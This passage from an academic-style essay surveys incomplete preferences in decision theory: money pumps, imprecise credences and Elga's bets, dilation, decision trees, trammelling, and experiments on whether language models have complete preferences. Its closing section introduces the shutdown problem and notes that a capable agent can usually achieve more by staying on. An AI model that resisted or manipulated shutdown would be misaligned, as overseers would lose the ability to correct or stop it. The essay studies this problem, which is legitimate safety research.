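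Finally, an agent could care about being steadfast. Gustafsson argues that if this is a second-order preference, the agent's overall preferences should already take it into account. He considers it irrational to value sticking to a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed.

None of these objections applies to DSM, which only asks the agent to choose between options when it prefers neither. The closest of the six to DSM is Gustafsson's "Conservative Approach", which he attributes to Rabinowicz. Under this approach, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this, his money-pump argument for completeness would fail.

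Gustafsson denies that it does. Suppose the graduate planned to refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump and keep A. At offer 4 she can still keep A or take B−, and she has no preference between them. When she made her plan, the only reason against B− was that she could have B instead, and B is no longer available. So he sees nothing irrational in taking B− now, even if it makes her earlier refusal of B look foolish.

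But her preferences don't favour B− either. Nobody thinks it irrational to toss a coin in such a case, even though the coin has nothing to do with the merits of law or poetry. Using her memory of B is at least as reasonable, and unlike tossing a coin, it never leaves her with an option worse than one she could have had.

She can also follow the Conservative Approach without believing that rationality requires it. Gustafsson notes that the approach conflicts with separability only if it is treated as a requirement. Separability permits her to keep A at offer 4, and she can be someone who always does. As Gustafsson reads him, Rabinowicz mainly claims that an agent can rationally expect to stick to its plans in this way. If the graduate expects this of herself, precaution makes her give up a dollar to avoid a mistake that she knows she won't make, which Gustafsson concedes is puzzling. This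 puzzle is a better reason to doubt precaution than to doubt her preferences.

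## Imprecise beliefs when bets and evidence come in sequence

An agent with imprecise beliefs may turn down a guaranteed profit if it comes in two parts. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues on this basis that perfectly rational agents have a single probability for every event. In the paper's opening example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Many philosophers would say that no exact probability is right for the claim that the next object will be toothpaste, and that a range such as 10% to 80% fits the evidence better. Elga replies that there is no good account of how someone with such a range should act. Roger White and Cian Dorr make the same complaint, according to *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022).

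### Two bets and a sure $5

The bent coin, whose chance of heads p is between 0.3 and 0.7, gives a simple version of Elga's case. An agent that cares only about money, and values every dollar equally, receives two offers in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails.
- Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails.

The agent knows about both offers in advance and will learn nothing about the coin between them. If it accepts both, it gains $5 however the coin lands. Elga's main premise is that any perfectly rational agent will accept at least one.

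Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10. An agent with a single probability accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one of them. For the agent with the bent coin, each bet's expected value ranges from −2.5 to 7.5. If it considers each bet on its own, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all permit it to refuse A and then B. It then loses no money but misses the sure gain from taking both bets, so in Petersen's terms it is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

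One could avoid this by making the agent bet according to the midpoint of its range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. A ticket that pays $100 on heads would then be worth exactly $50 to the agent, and it is strange for evidence too thin to determine a probability to determine a price to the cent. In a later correction, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) adds that the midpoint rule has a more serious problem, because Sarah Moss found a case in which an agent who follows it bets as no agent with precise probabilities would.

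### Making the second choice fit the first

On one proposal, an agent who refuses A should drop the distributions that favoured accepting it, which leaves chances of heads from 0.6 to 0.7. Bet B is then worth at least $5, so the agent accepts it. But the agent has changed its mind about the coin without any new evidence. Elga compares this agent to someone who is unsure whether it will rain and could reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket. Putting on the poncho would make this person confident of rain, and putting on the jacket would make them confident of dry weather.

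The agent can leave its beliefs alone and choose between whole plans instead:

| Plan | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only A | 15 − 25p | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Accept only B | 25p − 10 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Accepting both bets yields $5 more than refusing both under every distribution, so all three rules exclude refusing both. They permit the other three plans because accepting only A is best when p is below 0.4, accepting both is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and accepting only B is best when p is above 0.6. An agent that refuses A must therefore accept B, much as the graduate who follows DSM must refuse A− once she has given up A.

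Elga's objection compares two situations facing Sally, who cares only about money. In the first, she has refused A and is now considering B. In the second, B is the only bet she is ever offered. Her beliefs and the sums at stake are the same in both, so Elga concludes that if Sally can rationally refuse B in the second, she can rationally refuse it in the first. Breaking a plan costs Sally nothing, and Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

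Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson have suggested versions of a different view, on which each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga replies by returning to the example of Sally, who in the first situation could remain perfectly rational only by accepting B.

The case of Sally relies on the same idea as Gustafsson's separability principle. She can reply, like the graduate, that her memory of A may settle a choice her preferences leave open. This explains how a rational agent can reliably avoid refusing both bets, but it doesn't show that every rational agent must, as Elga's premise requires. That requirement holds only if an offer Sally can no longer take affects what she may rationally do now.

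### Looking ahead

Elga originally counted Γ-maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets, but withdrew this in the errata after Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that a Γ-maximin agent can predict its own choices. If it has accepted A, adding B guarantees $5, while keeping A alone might be worth as little as −$2.50, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, accepting B might be worth as little as −$2.50 and refusing B is worth nothing, so it will refuse B. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing A leads to nothing, so the agent accepts A.

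In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a Γ-maximin agent takes at least one bet whatever its range for p. If the lowest chance of heads is above 0.4, B has a positive expected value under every distribution, so an agent that refuses A will accept B. If the lowest chance is 0.4 or less, refusing A has an expected value of zero or less under the distribution that gives that chance, whatever the agent does next. Accepting A secures at least $5, because the agent can then accept B, so the agent accepts A. The proof assumes that the agent remembers its first choice and is certain that it will choose rationally and keep the same beliefs.

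Looking ahead doesn't help an agent that follows maximality or E-admissibility. Its rule permits it to accept or refuse B whatever it does about A, so it can't work out which it will do. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it will accept B, whether or not it accepts A. The prospect of B then adds the same expected value to accepting A as to refusing it, so the first choice depends only on the expected value of A itself. Since that is negative when p is 0.7, the agent may refuse A, and may then refuse B as well.

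Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that it is unrealistic to expect people to look ahead, even if they use Γ-maximin. When people lack a precise probability for rain on a distant date, they may pay 45 cents for a $1 ticket on one occasion and refuse on another, even though their evidence and preferences are the same. Similarly, someone guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets could easily have given the other answer. If people's choices about B are this arbitrary, they can't predict those choices when considering A.

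Yet Mahtani agrees with Elga that refusing both bets would be stupid, and thinks ordinary people wouldn't do it. A theory should therefore explain why betting that is usually erratic becomes orderly in this case. Choosing by plans or sequences can explain this, if one accepts its other drawbacks. Requiring precise probabilities also has a problem. If people with precise probabilities can still bet erratically, they could still refuse both bets. If they can't bet erratically, then almost everyone is irrational in the everyday sense, because almost everyone wavers over some bets.

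This is a good objection to Γ-maximin as a description of people. It is weaker against an agent that follows the rule, because the agent's later choices aren't arbitrary and it can predict them. The same is true of an agent that follows maximality but has a fixed habit for choosing when it has no preference, which Mahtani allows for.

### Accepting that one may refuse both

Elga supports the main premise only by inviting readers to imagine someone refusing both bets. Isaac Levi rejected a similar appeal in 1985, saying that an agent need not use the same distribution for two separate choices. Seidenfeld had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2, and replied that cowards may be rational.

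The premise doesn't follow from the principle that one should never choose a dominated option. As Chandler points out, the agent never faces a choice between accepting both bets and refusing both, because it can decide only on A at the first offer and only on B at the second. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also conclude that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them.

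Moss defends refusing both bets in cases where someone genuinely changes their mind between the offers, for example after much time and effort. Mahtani grants this but replies that in Elga's case the second offer follows immediately and the bet's subject is hardly worth agonising over.

Even if all of this is right, the agent may still have a practical problem. It misses the $5 even if its refusals are rational, and if someone makes it the same two offers every day, it may miss $5 every day. So even an agent that rejects Elga's premise has a reason to choose by plans.

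### Evidence that makes beliefs less precise

Agents with imprecise beliefs can also run into trouble when they learn something. Let X be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and E the event that the stranger's next object is toothpaste. The agent treats the two as independent, and its probability e for E ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who has seen both results will say only whether they match, which they do if X and E both happened or neither did.

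For any value of e, the coin lands heads and E happens with probability e/2, and the coin lands tails and E doesn't happen with probability (1 − e)/2. The probability of a match is therefore always 1/2. The probability of heads becomes (e/2) ÷ (1/2) = e if the friend reports a match, and 1 − e if the friend reports a mismatch. The agent started with a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads, and after either report its probability covers the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

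This is called dilation. Larry Wasserman and Seidenfeld published the first detailed formal treatment of it in 1993. The usual way to update a credal set is to condition each distribution in it separately. Chandler notes that White considers dilation a reason to doubt this method, and that James Joyce has defended the method.

The agent knows beforehand that its range for heads will be 0.1 to 0.9 whatever the friend reports, yet it shouldn't adopt that range now, which seems odd. But the two reports lead to different beliefs with the same range. After a match, heads is exactly as probable as toothpaste under every distribution, and after a mismatch it is as probable as no toothpaste. If e is 0.8, for example, a match raises the probability of heads to 0.8 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. The range alone doesn't show this, which suggests that dilation is less paradoxical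 than it looks. Dilation can still affect what the agent does.

### Paying to avoid free information

Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins $11 if the fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. Without the friend's report, the bet is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = $0.50, and a Γ-maximin agent accepts it. After either report, the probability of heads may be as low as 0.1, so the bet may be worth as little as 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 10 = −$7.90, and the agent refuses it.

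If the agent foresees this, it knows that hearing the report will leave it with nothing and that not hearing it is worth 50 cents, so it will pay up to 50 cents to keep the friend quiet. In his errata, Elga credits Seidenfeld with the first proof, in 2004, that Γ-maximin can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. An agent with a single probability never has to, because it can always act as it would have without the information.

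The Γ-maximin agent could also ignore the report, if it were able to stick to a plan. It has four plans for what to do once it has heard the friend:

| Plan | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet only after a match | 10.5e − 5 | −3.95 to 4.45 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | 5.5 − 10.5e | −3.95 to 4.45 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

If the agent chooses a plan before hearing any report, it will choose to always bet, because that plan has the highest guaranteed value, and it will have no reason to silence the friend. The trouble comes from considering each report separately. The agent then guards against the worst case for that report, which is that e is 0.1 after a match and 0.9 after a mismatch, even though e can't have both values. An agent that updates in the infra-Bayesian way avoids this and keeps to the plan.

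Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same plans here. Always betting is best when e is between about 0.476 and 0.524, betting only after a match is best above that range, and betting only after a mismatch is best below it. Never betting is 50 cents worse than always betting whatever the value of e, so both rules exclude it. They also forbid paying the friend to keep quiet, since always betting gives the same bet without the fee.

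But after either report, both rules also permit the agent to refuse the bet, which may be worth anything from −$7.90 to $8.90. An agent that considers each report separately may therefore never bet, just as it may refuse both of Elga's bets. If it follows Bewley's inertia assumption and keeps the status quo whenever it has no preference, it won't bet after hearing the report. If it foresees this, it would rather pay up to 50 cents than hear the report, as the Γ-maximin agent would. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore avoid the problem only if the agent can expect to follow a sensible plan.

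These two rules also let an agent pay a surprising amount for information. If e is 0.9, betting only after a match is worth $4.45, compared with 50 cents for betting without the report, so the agent may pay up to $3.95 for a report on whether the fair coin and the toothpaste match. It may also refuse to pay anything, because the report is worthless if e is 0.5.

*Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives a less exotic example. A walker must decide whether to take a waterproof, and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. With precise probabilities, the newspaper is worth buying if it costs less than 1.2 units of utility. Huntley and Troffaes then give these probabilities only 90% of the weight and let the other 10% go to any distribution. Under maximality, the walker must now buy the newspaper if it costs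 less than 0.58 and must not buy it if it costs more than 1.58. Between those prices either choice is permissible, just as imprecise beliefs leave a range of prices at which someone may either buy or refuse a bet.

### Whole plans and single choices

Decision trees have two standard solution methods. The normal-form method lists every plan, works out what each would yield in every state, and applies the decision rule once to the whole list. The extensive-form method applies the rule separately at each point of choice, given what the agent would know by then. The two methods agree when the agent has a single probability distribution that gives every event in the tree a positive probability, but they may disagree when the agent has a credal set, as the example of the friend's report shows.

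The normal-form method soon becomes impractical, because a tree with n choices on every path has at least 2ⁿ plans. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, therefore start from the last choices and work backwards, keeping every partial plan that the rule permits. They combine the remaining partial plans into longer ones, then apply the rule to those. Huntley and Troffaes studied when a version of this procedure leaves the same plans as the normal-form method.

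They prove that the two agree on every tree if and only if the rule meets four conditions:

- If two options pay the same in every state that is still possible, the rule treats them alike (roughly).
- Removing options that the rule excludes doesn't change which of the others it permits.
- An option that the rule excludes from a menu remains excluded when the menu grows (property α).
- If the rule excludes part of a plan at some point in the tree, it also excludes the whole plan when compared with plans that differ only from that point on.

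Maximality and E-admissibility meet all four conditions, provided that every distribution in the credal set gives every state a positive probability. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. To see why maximality meets it, suppose that Y is better than X under every distribution once the agent has learned some event. Consider two plans that differ only in whether they use X or Y at that point. Under any distribution, the difference in expected utility between the plans is the difference between X and Y given the event, multiplied by the event's probability. If that probability is positive, the plan with Y is better too. If some distribution gives the event zero probability, the advantage disappears under that distribution, as can also happen when the agent has only one distribution.

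Interval dominance fails the fourth condition because it ignores what the two plans have in common. Suppose a fair toss gives the agent either the bet f, which pays 4 if the bent coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, or a choice between a sure 1 and a sure 1.9. If the agent reaches that choice, the rule excludes the sure 1. But before the toss, the plan to take 1 is worth between 1.1 and 1.9, and the plan to take 1.9 is worth between 1.55 and 2.35. These ranges overlap, so the rule permits both plans, although the first is worth 0.45 less whatever the bent coin's probability of heads.

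Working backwards with interval dominance can still serve as a first pass, because it keeps every plan that maximality permits and removes every plan that interval dominance would exclude if applied to the full list.

Γ-maximin fails the fourth condition more seriously. In the example of the friend's report, working backwards leaves only the plan of never betting, which is worse than always betting under every distribution. Levi's rule of breaking ties by security violates property α, so by Huntley and Troffaes's theorem the two methods must also disagree on some trees for Levi's full rule, even though they agree for E-admissibility alone.

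In another of Huntley and Troffaes's examples, someone can pay to test a site for oil before deciding whether to drill. The normal-form method compares ten options at once, while working backwards compares at most three at a time and leaves only one plan, to drill without testing. So imprecise beliefs don't always leave an agent with many permissible plans.

By the theorem, the two methods produce the same list of plans, but the agent might not carry out the one it chooses. In Elga's case, working backwards with maximality removes nothing at the second offer and then excludes refusing both bets at the first. Yet if the agent refuses A and then applies maximality afresh to B, it may refuse B too. Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that only the agent's resolve keeps it to a plan, and that one might accept normal-form solutions only when the agent can't change its mind, for example because it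 has instructed others to act for it.

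## Pressures that could complete an agent's preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid every sure loss by planning ahead and still end up acting like an expected utility maximiser. It might settle its gaps in advance because it gains by doing so, or it might settle them one at a time over many choices. Training might also produce agents that have no gaps to begin with.

### A committee with vetoes

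In *Why Not Subagents?*, the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell compare an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and a veto. The committee swaps one option for another only if every member prefers the new one. The graduate would be a committee of two. Both members value law at 10, but one values poetry at 50 and the other at 2.

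In their example, David and John must share a pizza, and the toppings have these utilities for them:

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less. The committee therefore has a gap between anchovy and mushroom and another between anchovy and pepperoni, just as the graduate has gaps between poetry and two versions of law. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee never gets from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

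John and David could do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee then ranks all five toppings, with anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni.

Whether both gain depends on which swaps they expect to be offered. Suppose they will have 80 dinners. On 20 they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 60 they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

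| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| John gives his up, and David has a one-in-three chance of doing so | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

David is worse off if both give up their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell instead propose that the two draw lots when they sign the contract. If David has a one-in-three chance of losing the veto, the expected number of anchovy dinners stays at 60 and the 20 mushroom dinners become pepperoni, so both gain.

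They claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of them. If an agent's preferences never fit this pattern, one can treat every unranked pair as a tie and represent the preferences with a utility function. They conclude that gaps are unstable, because an agent with gaps can gain by committing to a way of filling them.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and point out some weaknesses. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes that they ignore future offers when voting on a swap but consider them when signing the contract. This combination would make sense if a designer or a training process with a longer view shaped the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

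### Planning ahead instead of signing a contract

Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent that plans ahead with a rule like DSM doesn't miss such gains. It will swap mushroom for anchovy if it knows it can then get pepperoni, so it has nothing more to gain from the contract.

A short-sighted agent does miss the pepperoni, but it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might have a reason to complete them, but Thornley shows that the designer gains from this only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and there is a 50% chance that choosing B would lead to an offer of A+ and a 50% chance that choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. Whichever the agent chooses, it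 has a 50% chance of missing a better option. If the chances are instead 60% for A+ and 40% for B+, making the agent always choose B cuts the risk to 40%. Teaching it to look ahead would cut the risk further without filling the gaps in its preferences.

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that an agent can use the probabilities of later offers. If there is an even chance that A+ will follow B, accepting B amounts to accepting a gamble between B and A+. The graduate doesn't rank that gamble against A, so neither accepting nor refusing B goes against her preferences.

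This is right about a single choice, but the committee's gain is available again when a plan covers several choices. Suppose the graduate is equally likely to face either of two situations. In the first, she has A and can swap it for B, and if she does, there is a 50% chance that she can then swap B for A+. In the second, she has B and can swap it for A. If she would refuse both swaps, she has an even chance of A or B. She could instead plan to accept B in the first situation, taking A+ if she can, and to toss a coin in the second. That gives her a 50% chance of B, a 25% chance of A and a 25% chance of A+, which is better than an even chance of A or B.

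If she considers both situations at the outset, DSM therefore rules out refusing in both. Thornley is right that she can get the gain without a contract, but to do so she has to make the same kind of trade-off between law and poetry that a contract would make for her.

### Weights that an observer finds afterwards

Suppose two utility functions represent an agent's preferences. We can plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities on the two functions. If the agent can choose between plans at random, the points fill a region with no dents or holes. A plan that no other plan beats on both functions lies on the region's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a weight for each function, and the plan maximises the weighted sum of the two expected utilities. The same geometry makes maximality and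 E-admissibility agree when mixtures are available.

In the pizza example, anchovy ranks below mushroom if David's utilities get less than one-third of the weight, between mushroom and pepperoni if they get between one-third and two-thirds, and above pepperoni if they get more than two-thirds. The contract that draws lots maximises the weighted sum only when David's weight is exactly two-thirds. Anchovy and pepperoni then tie, so it makes no difference whether David keeps the veto.

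As with the graduate's choice between two careers, weights inferred from a plan don't show that the agent used them to choose it. Petersen gives an example in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that we can adapt to the graduate. Suppose she will work two one-year contracts and cares about each year separately. In the first year she can have A or B+, and in the second A+ or B. She shouldn't take A and then B, because B+ followed by A+ also gives her one year of each kind of work, with an extra dollar in both. The other three plans are all permissible:

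| First year | Second year | What an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Law is worth at least a dollar more than poetry |
| B+ | A+ | The two are worth the same, to within a dollar |
| B+ | B | Poetry is worth at least a dollar more than law |

Each plan fits a different complete ranking, so the weights inferred from one graduate's plan could give wrong predictions about another graduate with the same preferences.

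*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes self-driving cars that choose a path by minimising a single weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights in advance through test scenarios, so the car has complete preferences by design. Engineers can instead have the machine list every option that no other option beats on all objectives. But Wang points out that the list doesn't show whether two options on it are equally good or incomparable.

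### Trammelling

An agent's fitted weights matter more if they predict what it will do next. Petersen discusses this problem as trammelling, in which an agent with gaps in its preferences comes to behave, over many choices, as if they were complete.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that DSM causes no trammelling in an agent that knows which choices it may face. They distinguish what an agent is permitted to choose from what it does choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards either. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. Similarly, an agent that follows one of several permissible plans becomes predictable, but its preferences don't change. Petersen adds that later choices don't alter this, because the plan already covers them.

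Wentworth objected that this "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the first step and from then on acts as if it had the complete ranking that fits the plan. Its later behaviour is just as complete even if the ranking isn't known beforehand. Petersen replied that when the agent picks a plan, it still regards several as equally choiceworthy and has no reason to shift probability from one to another. If it picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B, it may well pick A+ the next time it faces that menu.

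The two-year example supports Wentworth's description of the behaviour. If the graduate takes A in the first year, DSM requires her to take A+ in the second, although she has a gap between A+ and B. Now suppose she has many one-year contracts ahead of her, each with its own salaries for law and poetry, and every extra dollar is worth the same to her. If she took law in a year when it paid $100 more than poetry, and poetry in a year when law paid $300 more, swapping the two choices would have earned her $200 more. So under an undominated plan, she takes law whenever its pay advantage is above a single cut-off and poetry whenever it is below. With the two utility functions from the committee example and 0.01 units of utility per dollar, the cut-off can lie anywhere from −$800 to $4,000, but once she settles on a cut-off, she acts like someone with complete preferences.

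Petersen is still right that the agent's preferences don't determine the cut-off, and that before choosing, the agent wouldn't pay to have one permissible cut-off rather than another. Which point matters more depends on whether we care about what an agent would pay for before it has a plan or what it does once it has one. The same question comes up in the shutdown problem.

Petersen has theorems for agents that do not foresee all their options. Suppose the graduate believes she has a single choice between A+ and B, and takes B. She then gets an unexpected chance to swap B for A. Because she has already turned down A+, Petersen's extended version of DSM forbids A, so she must keep B even though she can't compare it with A.

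Petersen proves that no such trammelling occurs if unexpected choices involve only options the agent already knew about. If new options appear, trammelling is limited. If all options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes, the agent remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. Roughly, unexpected choices can rule out inferior versions of law and poetry, but not the best version of each.

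This limit depends on a strong assumption, that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. The graduate doesn't meet it, because she can compare her law job with the same job at $4,000 more, and the higher-paid job with poetry, but not her original job with poetry. The theorem suits agents whose preference gaps remain however much an option is improved. It also doesn't cover chance events, which Petersen leaves for later work.

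### Whether artificial agents will have complete preferences

A common argument holds that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if they maximised expected utility. Bales (2023) sets out this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concludes that it fails. According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper, we could predict the behaviour of AI systems in this way if three claims were true: they will avoid exploitation, avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

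All three claims are open to doubt. Against the first, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Bales's argument that maximising expected utility can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits, so a capable system might accept some risk of exploitation. An agent that follows DSM is a counterexample to the second, if maximising means more than fitting weights to its choices afterwards. The third fails unless we know something about the utility function, since one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some utility function, even the behaviour of an "agent" that does nothing.

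Competition could also push agents toward complete preferences. Agents that leave gains untaken, as a committee with vetoes does, should lose out to agents that don't. Wentworth and Lorell apply this argument to financial markets, which most economists say do not behave like a single agent. They argue that if this is true, traders are missing gains that contracts could give them, and anyone who arranged the contracts could take a share. But markets have long been highly competitive. If they still don't behave like a single agent, such contracts must be hard to arrange, and competition may complete preferences only slowly.

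Training may be a stronger pressure. If a training process scores each outcome with a single number, any two outcomes are either ranked or tied, and an agent trained to score highly may learn that ranking. It need not, because training shapes an agent's choices only to the extent that they affect its score. Designers can also choose a reward that encourages gaps in the agent's preferences.

Simplicity may also favour complete preferences, because an agent with a complete ranking doesn't need the memory that DSM requires. An agent with little memory might do best to settle its preferential gaps by a fixed habit, such as always choosing poetry. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish such a habit from a preference.

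An agent with gaps may also have little reason to resist these pressures. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to avoid coming to prefer Y, because it would then choose what it now thinks worse. But if the graduate came to prefer law to poetry, she would choose law, which she does not now think worse. Thornley regards this as a serious limitation. The philosopher Tim Williamson has argued that agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling one can lead an agent to make other choices that it now thinks worse. Thornley found the short version of this argument unconvincing.

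### What forced choices measure

*Utility Engineering* provides the main evidence that language models acquire complete preferences as they get larger. The study gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". It asked each question in both orders and repeated it, usually ten times. It then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies at random around an average. It measured completeness by a language model's average confidence in its choices. It also found that the largest models' preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes had less than a 1% chance of being cyclic.

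Some models always answered "A" to certain questions, whichever outcome came first. The researchers averaged the two orders, which gives each outcome 50%, and treated the result as indifference. They defend this by showing that the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. But a model with a preferential gap might also answer "A" every time, and averaging would then record the gap as indifference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar study that gave each option half a vote whenever a model failed to choose, so a refusal to rank two outcomes also counted as indifference.

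Models answer very differently when they have a neutral option. According to *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the same countries on a five-point scale and chose the midpoint, "No preference", for every pair. Without the midpoint, its answers again implied unequal values. In *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), 24 models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers.

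Neutral answers don't prove that models have gaps in their preferences. "Equal Preference" literally means indifference, "Depends" may be a request for more detail, and a model may have learned to avoid sensitive comparisons. A sweetened question, which improves one of the options, would help test for indifference. A model that is indifferent between saving one life in either of two countries should prefer saving two lives in one country to saving one in the other.

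Neutral answers do cast doubt on whether forced choices measure preferences. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values using only the comparisons in which it had expressed a preference, then checked the ranking against the model's forced choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for a ranking based on forced answers. This suggests that many of the forced answers were closer to guesses than to preferences.

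In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether a model's choices come from a single ranking. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of items, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. When deciding whom a runaway car should kill, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one noisy ranking did. Chawla and colleagues describe the model as a parliament in which one randomly selected member makes each decision, unlike Wentworth and Lorell's committee.

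The number of rankings ranged from about one to five. It took nearly five to account for one model's judgements about which of two cities has more people, even though that question has a right answer. Several rankings can therefore reflect ignorance rather than conflicting values. The test that Chawla and colleagues used to reject a single ranking also assumes that every option has the same amount of noise. The statistical model in *Utility Engineering* allows more noise for some outcomes than others, so the test doesn't rule that model out.

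Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of choices per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking agreed with the model's more likely answer on every pair. The model gave at least 90% probability to the answers that fitted a ranking in only 8 sets, and a mixture of rankings could explain the model's probabilities in only 13. Wasson and colleagues required the mixture to fit each set of choices, whereas Chawla and colleagues asked only whether it predicted better than one ranking, which may explain much of the disagreement.

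The models looked far more orderly after Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets. Four of the five then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these four, that ranking did not appear in any individual set. *Utility Engineering* also averages over orders and repeated answers before looking for a ranking, so it may likewise find rankings that the models don't show in any single set of answers.

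Two features of Ajavi and colleagues' experiment with better and worse versions of statements make gaps hard to detect. First, they set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, so a model with no preference may give the same answer every time and look decisive. Second, they counted a failure only when an improvement made a statement less popular, so a model that ignored every improvement would pass, even though this is how one expects a model with a gap to behave. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, also had notably flat results as the statements improved. These may reflect gaps, or comparisons so one-sided that no improvement could matter. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, in the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, so some failures probably came from hasty answers.

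A single forced choice can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, but a pattern of choices could come close if researchers improved both options. Suppose a model picks A+ over A 99% of the time, but is evenly split between A and B and almost evenly split between A+ and B. The statistical model in *Utility Engineering* can explain this without a gap if B's utility varies so much that improving A hardly matters. For example, if A+ has an average utility 1 higher than A's, and the standard deviations are 0.3 for A and A+ and 10 for B, A+ beats B only 54% of the time.

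That explanation fails if the model also picks B+ over B 99% of the time, because B's utility then can't vary that much. If the two improvements are equally large and A and B are evenly matched, A+ should beat B at least 95% of the time. An even split between A+ and B would be strong evidence against a single noisy utility function. It would not prove that there was a gap in the model's preferences, since a model that used a different complete ranking for each answer would make the same choices.

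## Incomplete preferences and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design a capable artificial agent that people can turn off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) breaks it into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. These are hard to combine because an agent can usually achieve more by staying on, whatever its goals are.

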